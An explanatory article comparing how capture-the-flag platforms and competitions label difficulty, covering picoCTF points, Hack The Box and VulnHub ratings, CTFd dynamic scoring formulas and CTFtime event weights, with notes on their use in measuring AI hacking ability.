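# Comparing Difficulty Labels Across Capture-the-Flag Platforms and Competitions

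## What is a capture-the-flag challenge, and what can a difficulty label describe?

A capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, is a computer security contest in which players attack, take apart or decode systems that the organisers have deliberately made vulnerable. A player who solves a challenge obtains a secret string, the flag, and submits it for points. The best-known contest has run at the DEF CON hacker conference since 1996. Schools and universities use CTF challenges for teaching, security professionals compete in them, and companies that build or test AI systems use them to measure how well those systems can hack. Most challenges have a difficulty label, which may be a number of points, a word such as Easy or Insane, or a skill level such as apprentice or expert. No common authority sets these labels, so a 300-point challenge in one contest may be far harder than one in another.

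### Flags, categories and formats

A flag usually has a fixed format, such as `flag{...}` with a random string or a joke between the braces, so players can recognise it and software can check it without a judge. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes the usual categories. In a web challenge, the player attacks a website, often through its database queries. A cryptography challenge supplies an encrypted message or a flawed implementation of a cipher. In reverse engineering, the player works out what a compiled program does, without its source code, to extract the flag. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the player has to make a vulnerable program on a remote server misbehave, for instance by sending more data than it has set memory aside for. In a forensics challenge, the flag is somewhere inside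 unknown data, such as a corrupted file or a recording of network traffic. These categories require different skills, so a mathematician might finish a 300-point cryptography challenge in an hour and have no idea how to begin a 100-point pwn challenge.

Most contests use the Jeopardy format, named after the American quiz show. The organisers publish a set of separate challenges, each worth points, and the team with the highest total wins. When one team solves a challenge, it remains intact for the others. Janse van Rensburg and Baker counted 879 events between 2015 and 2020 on CTFtime, a community website that lists competitions and ranks teams, and found that more than 87% were Jeopardy contests.

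The attack-defence format is older. Every team runs a copy of the same vulnerable services, steals flags from its rivals' copies and repairs its own. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, a post for the security firm OtterSec, explains that the game runs in short rounds called ticks, and that a team's score for each tick depends on how many flags it stole and whether its own services stayed up. A service in such a game has no fixed difficulty, because it gets harder to attack whenever a rival patches it. Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out that a much stronger team can prevent some of the others from ever making a successful attack. Difficulty labels for single challenges therefore apply mainly to the Jeopardy format.

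Timed events also differ from practice platforms that stay open all year. Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF has both a yearly contest and a permanent practice section, picoGym. In *CTF for education*, Lyu, Dotson and colleagues (2026) found more than 270 exercises in picoGym, each worth between 10 and 500 points. Hack The Box, another practice platform, rates its challenges from Very Easy to Insane. Lyu and colleagues also describe "wargames" such as OverTheWire, which are sets of challenges that players work through on remote machines with no time limit. Teams in a timed event all start and stop together, whereas people use a practice platform at different times over many years, and some of them will have read a published solution first. Two hundred solves after a weekend are therefore different evidence about a challenge from two hundred solves after five years.

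### One challenge, a whole event, or a person

A challenge label rates everything the player has to deal with in one challenge, including the setting of the flaw. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous hacking abilities, presents a difficulty score in *Introducing SOLVE*. It uses the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. Irregular holds that Heartbleed can't be rated by itself, because it is unclear what the attacker can see and what the attacker wants. A challenge from the 2014 contest PlaidCTF can be rated, because it gave the player an old web server with the flaw in it and the flag in its memory. The same flaw makes an easier challenge if the player gets the server's source code or a hint, and a harder one if the vulnerable program runs under an account with few privileges, since the player must then find a further way to take control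 of the machine.

An event weight, by contrast, describes a whole competition. It is a number from 0 to 100 that CTFtime gives an event and uses to rank teams. A heavily weighted event can still open with a few simple warm-up tasks, so the weight doesn't measure the difficulty of any one challenge.

Third, a label may describe who could solve a task. An expertise tier, such as apprentice or expert, therefore contains a claim about people as well as about the task. The same words also serve as plain difficulty labels. In *Challenge Scoring System*, the rules for a contest run by the training company EC-Council, "Apprentice" means Very Easy and "Grandmaster" means Hard. Irregular's 0-to-10 score mixes the two uses. An expert security researcher can solve a challenge rated 7.0 to 8.9, but that band is called Hard, and the Expert band begins at 9.0. Anyone who reads that an AI system "solves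 expert challenges" would need to know which meaning was intended.

### Judgement and experiment

Irregular distinguishes two ways of arriving at a difficulty rating, which it calls judgement and experiment.

Judgement means that the challenge's author, or an evaluator who has studied it, decides how hard it is. The result may be a word or a fixed number of points. For example, NYU CTF Bench, a collection of challenges for testing AI systems, takes its challenges from CSAW, a student competition at New York University, and keeps the values between 1 and 500 points that their authors chose. Judgement takes little effort and works for a challenge that nobody has attempted yet. However, authors can misjudge their own challenges, and CTFd, a company whose software runs many CTFs, introduced a different scoring method partly to make up for this. Authors also have different standards. Irregular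 notes that even when each author is consistent, words like "easy" and "hard" from separate sources are difficult to compare.

Experiment means letting people try a challenge and recording what happens. One common measure is the solve rate, the share of teams or people who solved the challenge, which makes sense only if the group is stated. At DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition that Irregular studied, 2,073 teams registered and 1,424 of them solved at least one challenge. A challenge solved by 142 teams would have a solve rate of 10% among teams that solved at least one challenge, but 7% among all registered teams. The other common measure is first solve time, also called time to first blood, which is the time from a challenge's release to the first correct flag from any team. Cybench, another set of challenges for testing AI systems, uses first solve time to measure the difficulty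 of challenges from four competitions.

The solve rate reflects everyone in the group, while the first solve time depends on a single team, which had its own reasons for choosing what to attempt first. Neither measure can distinguish between unsolved challenges, even if one would have taken another hour to solve and the other another month. Nobody solved one of the DownUnderCTF challenges that Irregular examined, so Irregular recorded its first solve time as 48 hours, the length of the contest.

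Measuring difficulty by experiment also takes a lot of work, because each new challenge needs a competition with enough players. The results apply only to the teams or people who took part, so a challenge can look easy because the players were strong.

### Fixed points and dynamic scoring

Points can come from either method. With fixed points the author's value stands throughout the contest. Under dynamic scoring a challenge's points fall as more teams solve it, so the final number is largely a record of results. CTFd's *Dynamic Value* gives a widely used formula:

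value = ((minimum − initial) / decay²) × solves² + initial

Here "initial" is the starting value, "minimum" is the lowest value allowed, and "decay" is the number of solves at which the challenge reaches that minimum. The software rounds the result up to a whole number and never goes below the minimum. Take an initial value of 500, a minimum of 100 and a decay of 20. The fraction is −400 / 400, or −1, and the formula shrinks to 500 minus the square of the number of solves. Ten solves leave 400 points and twenty leave 100. If the organisers set the decay to 100 instead, the same solves hardly move the price:

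| Solves | Points left (decay 20) | Points left (decay 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 475 | 499 |
| 10 | 400 | 496 |
| 15 | 275 | 491 |
| 20 | 100 | 484 |

The curve is a parabola, flat at first and then steep. With a decay of 20, the first solve takes off 1 point and the twentieth takes off 39. CTFd chose this shape so that high-value challenges lose points slowly at first. Each reduction also applies to teams that have already solved the challenge, so the first team and the twentieth both end up with 100 points.

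A challenge's final point value depends on who competes. If five teams in a beginners' contest solve it, it ends at 475 points, but if eighteen teams in a stronger contest solve the same challenge, it ends at 176. The number of teams competing also matters, because the formula uses the number of solves, not the solve rate. Twenty solves bring the value to 100 whether 40 teams compete or 2,000, although half the teams succeeded in the first case and one in a hundred in the second.

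Organisers also choose the scoring rule. SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula* (2026) starts at 500 points and subtracts 10 for each further solve, down to 100. After twenty solves, a challenge is still worth about 300 points, whereas the parabola with a decay of 20 has already reached its minimum. Another CTF platform, rCTF, lists six rules in its documentation, *Scoring providers*. One gives a challenge its full value while it has at most two solves and no points from the third. Another sets the value by how late in the event the first solve came, regardless of the number of solves. Debono mentions that AI systems now solve most Jeopardy challenges at the first attempt, and that some contests have adopted steeper curves as a stopgap so that one challenge AI cannot solve can decide the result. A challenge's final score of 350 points therefore depends on the challenge, the competitors and the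 rule, and nobody can separate their effects without the contest's records.

### Order, distance and translation

Easy, Medium and Hard rank challenges by difficulty, but they do not show whether the step from Easy to Medium is as large as the step from Medium to Hard. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) calls such a scale ordinal and gives the hardness of minerals as a classic example. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured.

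The distinction matters when someone averages the labels. If Easy is 1, Medium is 2 and Hard is 3, a team that solved one Easy and one Hard challenge averages 2, the same as a team that solved two Mediums. Coding Hard as 10 would preserve the order equally well, but the first team would then average 5.5. Stevens accepted that researchers compute such averages anyway and often learn something from them, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Irregular treats the steps as equal when it codes DownUnderCTF's labels from 1 for Beginner to 4 for Hard for a statistical comparison. Although points look more like a proper scale than words do, an author who awards 400 points for one challenge and 200 for another has not shown that the first is twice as hard. A first solve time of four hours is twice as long as one of two hours, but that doesn't settle whether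 the challenge is twice as difficult.

Educational testing has dealt with translation between scales for about a century. In *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a chapter in a standard handbook, Moses (2025) uses "linking" for any method of relating scores from different tests and "equating" for its strictest form, after which a score from one test can stand in for a score from the other. Equating requires both tests to measure the same ability, with equal and high reliability. The conversion must be symmetric, so that a score converted to the other scale and back returns to its original value. It must also be the same whichever group of people supplied the data. Moses writes about test-takers' scores, whereas a challenge label describes a task, but the requirements carry over fairly well. For example, a table that converts 500 different point values into five words is not symmetric, because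 "Medium" cannot be converted back into one number.

Even professional test-makers do not meet all of this when the tests differ. The published tables that convert between the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, depend on who took the tests. One table came out differently for women and men, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT score and a quarter of the ACT score. Moses also reports a rule of thumb from earlier work that test-makers should produce these tables only if the two sets of scores correlate at 0.866 or more. At that level, knowing a person's score on one test halves the uncertainty about the other, since 1 − √(1 − 0.866²) is about 0.5. The method for aligning two scales works on any data, even two lists of random numbers, so a neat conversion table is not evidence that the scales are related.

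People attempt such translations for CTF labels mainly because of AI. Irregular wants to state that a system reliably solves challenges at one level of difficulty, struggles at a higher one and fails above that, without paying people to attempt every challenge. Existing results use whatever difficulty label the test used. Suppose one AI system solves the 400-point CSAW challenges in NYU CTF Bench, and another solves Cybench challenges that took the fastest human team two hours. To decide which system is better at hacking, someone has to work out how long a 400-point CSAW challenge would take the fastest human team.

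## What do the difficulty ratings on picoCTF and Hack The Box mean?

picoCTF and Hack The Box both label some of their challenges Easy, but they have different players in mind. Carnegie Mellon University created picoCTF for school students, many of whom have never programmed. Hack The Box releases new content every week as competition for experienced hackers, and its ratings depend mainly on how many steps an attack takes and how complex they are.

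### Who picoCTF is for

The first picoCTF, in spring 2013, was open to American students in grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. The organisers divided its 57 challenges into four levels (Chapman and Brumley, 2013, *picoCTF*). Level 1 was for students with no programming experience and Level 2 for those who had taken an introductory course. Level 3 was for students of Advanced Placement Computer Science, a university-level course taught in American high schools. Level 4 challenges ranged from difficult to as hard as those in professional contests.

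The field has since become much broader. *pico-Boo!* (Owens, Fulton and colleagues) reports that the 2018 contest had 27,221 participants from 154 countries, and that only half of them were eligible for the school prizes. picoCTF described its 2026 contest as being for middle school, high school and college students, and anyone aged 13 or over could enter. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports from the platform's records that 4,338 of that year's 14,286 participants, about 30%, were in middle or high school. A solve rate for the whole field therefore mostly describes people who are not school students.

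Until late 2020, picoCTF closed between contests. Now picoGym stays open all year, with challenges from earlier contests and some new ones. Teams of up to five have about ten days for the contest. CyLab, the university's security institute, is turning picoCTF into a broader platform called CyLab Security Academy.

### How picoCTF sets points and labels

In 2013 the picoCTF organisers gave each challenge between 20 and 200 points according to how difficult they expected it to be. Chapman and Brumley found a correlation of −0.8 between a challenge's points and the number of teams that solved it, which they took as a sign that the predictions were accurate. The points accounted for about 64% of the variation in solves. Part of the correlation may come from the game's structure, though. Teams had to solve three of the five Level 1 challenges to open Level 2, so fewer teams saw the later challenges,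 which were probably worth more points.

Challenges at the same level could also vary widely in difficulty. Byte Code and RSA were both Level 3 challenges, meant for the same kind of student. Byte Code required teams to work out what a compiled Java program did and find the key inside it, and 1,146 teams solved it. Only 228 solved RSA, which was about a widely used encryption method.

picoCTF's current point values partly reflect a challenge's purpose. Its *Problem Developer Guidance* recommends values towards 100 and 200 points for challenges meant mainly for teaching, and towards 400 and 500 for more novel ones. It recommends adjusting difficulty once a working prototype exists. Teaching challenges should also be solvable in the webshell, a command line that runs in the browser, because most people who play at school have nothing else. A challenge worth 400 or 500 points may need other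 software. A student might therefore fail a 400-point challenge because the idea is unfamiliar, the school computer lacks the right tool, or both.

picoCTF also labels challenges Easy, Medium or Hard, and the guidance doesn't define these words. The results give Hard a rough meaning. Kearns and colleagues report that 5–7% of the field solved the hard challenges in the years before 2026. In 2026 the rate rose above 18%, and they consider help from AI the most plausible main cause.

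The people who write and test the challenges also affect the labels. Owens and colleagues explain that two core developers wrote most of the easier problems for 2018, while members of the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, the university's competitive hacking team, concentrated on the more novel and difficult ones. Before the first contest, students at two Pittsburgh high schools tried out Level 1. In response, the organisers made the difficulty rise more gradually and added hints to every challenge. Venax (2025), on picoCTF's blog, advises authors to have other players test their challenges, preferably people with CTF experience. Experienced testers are good at finding shortcuts the author missed, but less able to judge what a 13-year-old will find hard.

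### How far the hardest picoCTF challenges go

The easiest challenges teach a single command. In one from 2018, the player connects to a remote server, which sends back a large amount of text, and finds the flag by searching for the word "pico". *PicoCTF 2018 Writeup*, a player's set of solutions, does this in one line. First Contact, a 2013 challenge, required players to examine a recording of network traffic. Of the 1,938 teams that solved at least one challenge that year, 1,368 (71%) solved it.

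At the other end of the 2013 contest, 96 teams, or 5%, solved ROP 1. It required a return-to-libc attack, in which the attacker redirects a program to run code already in its memory. Chapman and Brumley say even graduate students have trouble with this technique. While 930 teams completed Level 3, only three completed Level 4.

The organisers have kept this range on purpose. They said in CyLab's *Nearly 40,000 compete in picoCTF* (2019) that they had not "dumbed-down" the challenges for younger students, and that the contest eventually tested even the most experienced hackers. Some school students can also write such challenges. High school students from the top three teams of earlier contests wrote every challenge for picoCTF's *picoMini by redpwn* (2021), a short event pitched at a "moderate to advanced-level".

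Roughly one in five American middle and high school teams solved at least one hard picoCTF challenge in 2025, and half did in 2026. Kearns and colleagues found that the teams ranked 6th to 50th in the world each year solved 71–92% of the hard challenges between 2021 and 2025. A Hard label on picoCTF therefore means that most of the platform's players will fail the challenge, though an expert may not find it hard.

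### Hack The Box's official ratings

Hack The Box has two main kinds of content for attackers, machines and challenges. A machine is a complete virtual computer that the player breaks into, usually by gaining an ordinary user's account and then full control, known as root access. Machines are rated Easy, Medium, Hard or Insane. A challenge is a much smaller exercise in one technique, and challenges use the same ratings plus Very Easy. Harder tasks earn more points.

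b3rt0ll0 (2021), in *New Machine Submission Process*, gave authors these criteria for rating their machines:

| Label | Typical number of steps | What the attack involves |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2–3 | Published exploits that work without changes, very basic scripting, no binary exploitation |
| Medium | About 3 | Straightforward custom attacks, simple scripts, a clear path |
| Hard | 3–5 | Several flaws used in sequence, complex concepts, more searching |
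| Insane | 5 or more, or 3 very hard ones | Any kind of attack, with false trails allowed if they have a purpose |

A three-step machine could have any of the four labels, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine the rating. An Insane rating may also reflect how many steps a machine has more than how hard each one is. Hack The Box's *Brainfuck* describes a 2017 Insane machine in which no single step is too difficult, but the player needs many different steps and exploits.

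Hack The Box users create most of the machines. The author proposes a difficulty category, a group of staff called the Release Committee evaluates the author's written solution, and the content team then tests the machine. The company's *Machine Submission Process* (Fischer) also tells authors that difficulty must come from the complexity of the attack and that players should not have to guess unreasonably. The official label is therefore a judgement by the author and staff, made before the public has tried the machine. In 2021 Hack The Box offered up to $300 for an Easy machine and up to $1,100 for an Insane one, so authors had a reason to aim for a higher label, and the staff review was the check on that incentive.

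Hack The Box defines the same words differently for Sherlocks, exercises in which the player investigates an attack after it has happened. Diablo's *Sherlocks Submission Requirements* bases their levels on the knowledge required and the expected time. A Very Easy investigation should take no more than an hour, an Easy one 2–4 hours, a Medium one 4–8 hours, a Hard one up to two days and an Insane one up to five days. Diablo adds that the times for the first three levels depend heavily on experience, and without a stated level of experience, those hours are only a rough guide.

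A player's rank on Hack The Box, from Noob to Omniscient, depends on the share of current machines and challenges the player has solved, not on their difficulty labels. Full control of a machine counts as 1, access to an ordinary user's account as 0.5, and a challenge as 0.1. Completing a machine requires both kinds of access, so it counts as much as fifteen challenges, whether the machine is rated Easy or Insane.

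### How users vote on difficulty

Gordon's *How to Play Machines* explains that users can also rate a machine's difficulty, but only after they submit a flag. For challenges, users rate difficulty from 10 to 100 in steps of ten, according to *hackthebox.challenge*, part of the manual for the unofficial programming tool PyHackTheBox. Hack The Box stores the average vote and the individual ratings separately from the official label, so votes do not automatically change an Easy challenge to Medium.

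Gordon's guide lists user difficulty as one way to sort machines. In a request to the company, *Restore User-Rated Difficulty Sorting for Machines*, Rovithis says a later change to the site removed this option for retired machines. Rovithis had used the votes to find a good starting point within each official level and to avoid machines that were harder or easier than their label suggested.

Only people who solve a Hack The Box machine can vote on its difficulty, so the average probably makes machines look easier than they are for everyone who tries them. Paying members can read official solutions to retired machines, and may vote on a machine they solved by following one. Voters have also seen the official label, which may influence them. An average that matches the label is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. A hard rating for an Easy machine is much stronger evidence against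 the label, because it comes from people who succeeded.

Players who accept the idea of an official difficulty scale can still disagree about where a machine belongs on it. Hack The Box rates its machine Horizontall Easy, but in *Official Horizontall Discussion*, a thread on the site's forum, one player complained that beginners could not be expected to hack such machines and asked the moderators to grade them by their real difficulty. Another called Horizontall "A good easy box for me!" These comments don't show which view was more common.

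### Easy compared with what?

Reviews of Easy content on Hack The Box often came from beginners who had found it very hard. In *When "Easy" isn't easy*, 0xdf (2024) responded that "Easy" has meaning only relative to a baseline. A task that is easy for an experienced penetration tester, someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses, may be very difficult for a university student who is new to security. A task that is easy for that student would in turn challenge a child who is still learning to read and type.

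The baseline difficulty at Hack The Box is high because many of the world's best hackers compete on its weekly releases. 0xdf compares these releases to marathons. Runners may call a flat course in mild weather easy, but most people could not finish it, and nobody expects to without training. The article directs beginners to 28 Very Easy machines with walkthroughs in the Starting Point section, and to guided questions for older Easy and Medium machines.

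This is a reasonable defence of the scale, because players who have solved twenty machines can use the labels to choose the next one. It also means that newcomers cannot tell from the labels whether they could solve a machine. The complaint about Horizontall and the praise for it may both have been accurate, because the players had different backgrounds.

Hack The Box still uses the scales 0xdf described. Its current help page, which mentions a subscription that started on 30 September 2026, lists four levels for machines and five for challenges. The company also still awards points based on a task's complexity.

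### Defining difficulty by technique

VulnHub, a website that offers vulnerable machines for download, defines its levels without reference to any kind of player. In VulnHub's *Defining Difficulty*, each level adds new techniques to those of the level below:

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Length of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Very Easy | Guessing passwords by brute force, SQL injection, exploits that work as published | Often one step to full control |
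| Easy | Command injection, cracking stored passwords | One exploit to get in, another to gain full control |
| Medium | Exploits that need changes, system administration knowledge | A short chain of flaws |
| Hard | No public exploits, a hardened operating system | A long chain |
| Very Hard | "The Unknown" | Flaws chained in several different ways |

Hack The Box's criteria for machines are quite similar to VulnHub's. Both are more useful than a one-word label because two people who disagree about whether a machine is hard can still agree that its published exploit needs changes before it works. VulnHub acknowledges that what one person finds hard another may find easy, and it warns that a machine's difficulty can change when someone releases a better tool or finds an unintended way in.

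A technique does not have one fixed difficulty. In SQL injection, the attacker enters text that a website's database mistakes for a command. VulnHub lists it under Very Easy. The first picoCTF put a challenge named SQL Injection in Level 3, for students with a stronger programming background, and 571 teams (29%) solved it. CTFd's *Challenge Levels*, which the company uses for its own events, runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and lists textbook SQL injection at both Level 3 (300–399 points) and Level 4 (400–499 points). The ratings differ partly because of what else the player has to do, since an injection that must get past a filter is harder than one that works at once.

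### Is "easy" on picoCTF the same as "Easy" on Hack The Box?

An Easy machine on Hack The Box can be much harder than an easy challenge on picoCTF, so finishing the easy picoCTF challenges may not prepare a beginner for one. The difference is large between Buffer Overflow 0 and Networked, for example. Buffer Overflow 0 was the first in a series of binary exploitation problems at picoCTF 2018, and Owens and colleagues describe it as the most basic building block they could test. Networked is an Easy machine on Hack The Box, summarised in *HTB*, a player's collection of notes.

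The program in Buffer Overflow 0 stores the player's input in a limited amount of memory near the return address, which determines what the computer runs next. Typing too many characters overwrites the address and crashes the program, and the crash prints the flag.

The attack on Networked has three main steps. The player first gets around a check on uploaded files to run code on the web server. The player then takes over an ordinary user's account by exploiting a scheduled task that handles its input unsafely. That user is allowed to run a network configuration script with full privileges, and a flaw in the script gives the player root access.

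| | Buffer Overflow 0 | Networked |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One program, with the flaw named in the title | A whole computer on a network |
| Steps | 1 | 3, plus the search for each flaw |
| Knowledge needed | Overlong input can overwrite memory | File uploads, Linux accounts and permissions, scheduled tasks, scripts |
| Goal | Crash the program | Gain an ordinary account, then root access |

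Besides having fewer steps, Buffer Overflow 0 has a title from which the player learns what to look for, whereas on Networked the player has to find each weakness among many parts of the system that work properly. Other Easy machines are longer. On Pandora, described in the same collection, the player has to obtain a first account, discover a monitoring program that outsiders cannot reach, and open a connection to it. The player then combines several flaws to take over a second account, and finally exploits another program to become root. That makes five steps, more than the 2–3 in Hack The Box's criteria, or three if only the accounts gained are counted.

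The labels would still not match if the scale were shifted by one level, so that Medium on picoCTF equaled Easy on Hack The Box. Buffer Overflow 1 requires the player to redirect the program to a chosen function, and Buffer Overflow 2 also requires the player to supply the function's inputs. Buffer Overflow 3 adds a canary, a value in memory that reveals whether someone has overwritten it. On CTFd's scale, similar tasks range from Level 0 for a simple crash to Level 3 for an overflow with a canary. Under the 2021 criteria, Easy Hack The Box machines contain no binary exploitation, so none of these tasks belongs on one. Yet picoCTF places such tasks near the bottom of its scale. PIE TIME, a binary exploitation challenge in which the program's location in memory changes each time it runs, was worth only 75 points in the 2025 contest, according to the player's write-up *picoCTF 2025* (2025).

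Hack The Box's challenges are closer to picoCTF's, since each also focuses on a single technique. Comparing the two still requires matching the category as well as the label. A student who has solved all four Buffer Overflow problems may never have searched a server for a way in, and many people who can break into Networked would not know how to start PIE TIME.

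## What does a CTFtime event weight measure?

A CTFtime event weight applies to a whole competition, unlike the ratings on picoCTF and Hack The Box, and determines how much a result there adds to a team's rating in the world ranking. It is closer to a measure of the event's reputation than of how hard the tasks were. The teams that played set most weights by vote, and they reward good organisation, variety and fun as well as difficulty. The event's earlier weight also limits how high the vote can go, so an event needs several years to reach the top of the scale.

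### How a weight enters a team's rating

CTFtime collects the final scoreboards of competitions and turns each team's result into rating points. Since 2017, CTFtime has counted only a team's ten best results in a year. In practice, the points for one result follow this formula:

rating points = weight × (team's points / winner's points + 1 / team's place)

The winner has a points share of 1 and an inverse place of 1, so it earns twice the weight. A team that finishes tenth with half the winner's points earns 0.6 times the weight.

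The official formula also seems to multiply the result by 1 + (place / number of teams), which would give a slightly larger bonus to teams that finished lower. CTFtime shows the formula only as an image, so this term comes from the text version vee1e wrote in *ctftimer.curses*, a small calculator program. In 2014, two users pointed out under CTFtime's explanation that the ratings no longer included this term, and recent scoreboards don't include it either.

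One result from 2025 shows this. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, entered OpenAI's model GPT-5 in three competitions, which Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, describe. At corCTF, which had a weight of 82, the entry finished 49th with 1,414 points, and the winner had 7,434:

- points share: 1,414 / 7,434 = 0.190
- inverse place: 1 / 49 = 0.020
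- rating points: 82 × 0.2106 = 17.27

The scoreboard on CTFtime gives 17.270. With the extra term, the figure would have been 19.06.

The same place and share of the points would have earned 20.28 rating points at a weight of 96.29 but only 7.72 at a weight of 36.65. That is a 2.6-fold difference, regardless of what the tasks were like.

The inverse place matters a great deal at the top of a scoreboard and very little further down. At the qualifier for LakeCTF 2025, the first two teams both scored 2,467 points, yet CTFtime gave 90 rating points to one and 67.5 to the other. Most teams get nearly all their rating points from their share of the winner's points. *b01lers 2025 wrapped*, an American university team's review of its year, lists 60.4 rating points for 32nd place at UTCTF and 53.9 for 7th place at corCTF. Even if UTCTF had the maximum weight of 100, these figures imply that the team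 had at least 57% of the winner's points there. At corCTF it had 51%. An easier contest, where dozens of teams finish most of the tasks, can therefore give a team more rating points than one where hardly any team comes close to the winner.

### Who sets the weight, and how fast it can rise

According to CTFtime's FAQ, *WTF is CTF?*, a weight comes either from a vote or from the site's administrators. Voting opens when the event starts and normally closes a week after it ends. Members of the previous year's top 50 teams can vote, as can members of teams that scored more than zero points. Since 2021, a team must also have taken part in at least two events, and a player must have joined the team before the event began. Each team has one vote, so CTFtime averages the votes of teammates. The organisers and the winning team can't vote.

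For an established event, the vote sets the weight of the next edition. According to CTFtime, a vote that closed in November 2024, apparently on GlacierCTF, ended at 52.57, and the site lists the same weight for GlacierCTF 2025. A new event has no earlier weight to use. According to OtterSec's organiser guide *After CTF*, teams at a first-time event receive their points only after the week of voting. Those voters are deciding how much their own results will count, which gives them a reason to vote for a high weight.

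The ceiling is 25 for a first-time event and for any event with a weight below 25. For other events it is 1.5 times the previous weight, or 2 times in the attack-defence format. A Jeopardy event whose voters always gave the maximum would develop like this:

| Edition | Weight used in the ranking | Highest possible result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 56.25 |
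| 4 | 56.25 | 84.38 |
| 5 | 84.38 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 |

An attack-defence event could have a weight of 100 in its fourth edition. No similar rule limits how far a weight can fall. In May 2025, CTFtime closed one vote at 33.42 out of a possible 91.005. That maximum implies that the event's weight was about 60.7 before the vote. Its next maximum would be about 50, so even perfect scores the following year could not restore the old weight.

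SekaiCTF's weight rose almost as fast as the rules permit. A 2024 vote on CTFtime, apparently for the third edition, ended at 55.00 out of a possible 55.44, and the vote for the fourth edition in 2025 ended at 79.25 out of 82.5. One voter in the 2024 poll found the challenges medium-hard to extremely hard and wrote that the weight should be "way way higher", but could give no more than 55. The weight in force at the time of that poll was about 37, which would have suggested a fairly easy contest to anyone who read it as a difficulty rating.

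### What voters reward

Difficulty helped raise SekaiCTF's weight in 2025. Most of the voters who left a comment gave it 82, the highest whole number allowed, and several of them wrote little more than "hard" or "tough". One argued that the quality and difficulty of the challenges deserved a high weight, and another wanted a final weight in the low 90s. However, two voters gave 35 and 30 because of an unsolvable challenge, which one of them had worked on for both days of the contest. If difficulty means the share of teams that fail, an unsolvable challenge is as difficult as possible, yet this one lowered the weight.

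Voters can also mark an event down for being hard. A third SekaiCTF voter enjoyed the contest but gave it 71, remarking that most of the challenges were at a high level. In the vote that fell to 33.42, one person gave 1 point and complained that the event was too hard and lacked a proper explanation. Others objected that it had only one web and one cryptography challenge, and that players had to guess what the author had in mind. One of them called the challenges tough and uninteresting and gave it 20.

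Guessing is the most common complaint in these votes. It makes a challenge harder to solve without making it a better test of skill, and experienced players dislike it. In November 2025, guessing, unreliable servers and a dispute over points the organisers had deducted from teams brought another event down to 35.46 out of 63.63 on CTFtime. In the May 2025 vote, a different contest received 48.17 out of 79.5 after its organisers had postponed it four times. A new event in 2021 ended at only 1.00 out of 25, with voters objecting to poor communication and a rule limiting entry to players of a particular nationality.

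Voters who liked an event often gave reasons that had little to do with difficulty. An event in September 2025 received 80.08 out of 99.03 on CTFtime, and voters praised its infrastructure, its creative challenges and how much fun they had. Several also liked that it had challenges for both beginners and experts. Easy contests can also score well. Voters described an event in June 2025 as beginner-friendly, and it received 65.05 out of 76.935. One voter who gave it 76 was playing their first CTF and called it the best they had ever played.

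Some voters object to high weights for easy events. In 2019 a voter on CTFtime wrote that entry-level contests are good for newcomers but should never get more than 30. Some people with this view vote tactically. In the June 2025 poll, one gave 1 point "for balance" because it was a beginners' contest, and in the September poll another gave 1 although they thought 55–65 would be fair. These votes are attempts to move the average rather than sincere opinions about the event.

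Voters also judge an event against the weight it already has. One critic on CTFtime objected that a reverse engineering challenge did not belong in a contest with a weight of 100. The same challenge might have drawn no objection at a new event.

### Why a weight is no challenge label

*The Ultimate Guide to Upcoming CTFs* (2025), published by the code-security vendor Snyk, offers a rule of thumb for reading weights as difficulty. Events above 90 are typically elite, those from 50 to 89 are intermediate to advanced, and those below 50 are often more accessible.

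Two events from spring 2025 don't fit this rule. DawgCTF describes itself as an introductory contest, and CTFtime lists it with a weight of 69. GPN CTF advertised some easy challenges in each category and "a majority of hard challenges", but had a weight of 46. By Snyk's rule, DawgCTF was the more advanced contest. A year later, CTFtime gave GPN CTF a weight of 69, exactly 1.5 times as much, evidently because voters had raised it to the maximum allowed. The event's description was the same and gave no indication that the tasks had become 50% harder.

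New events are even less comparable by weight. A first edition in November 2025 received a weight of 25, and two voters called it really hard. Another first edition, in May 2026, had a weight of 19.94 while voting was still open, and one voter who gave it 25 called it easy and "suitable for 25w". Both weights fall in Snyk's accessible range because first editions cannot get more than 25.

Most events also mix easy and hard challenges. pwn.college's *SekaiCTF 2025* explains that the organisers designed the contest for intermediate and advanced players but also included tasks for beginners. Scores at corCTF were similarly spread out. About 360 of the 474 teams scored at least 109 points, and dozens of them finished with between 109 and 111, probably from solving a single easy challenge. The winner had 7,434 points and the third team had 4,422. A player who solved one challenge at an event with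 a weight of 82 might have solved the same one as hundreds of other teams.

Averages by organiser lose still more information. CTFtime's *CTFs*, a list of event series, gives these figures:

| Series | Events | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| PlaidCTF | 15 | 89.26 |
| ångstromCTF | 9 | 58.33 |
| corCTF | 5 | 58.20 |
| Real World CTF | 8 | 57.20 |
| SECCON CTF | 28 | 47.20 |
| CSAW, qualifying round | 15 | 32.52 |
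| CSAW, final | 15 | 26.35 |
| Hack The Box CTF | 24 | 26.26 |
| picoCTF | 6 | 0.00 |

SECCON's average of 47.20 covers 28 events, whereas Snyk reports a weight of 100 for SECCON's December 2025 qualifier alone. corCTF's average includes the years before its weight reached 82. If an organiser runs both a beginners' contest and an elite one under the same name, the average doesn't describe either contest. Hack The Box's 26.26 is also unrelated to its machine ratings, because it refers to the separate contests the company organises.

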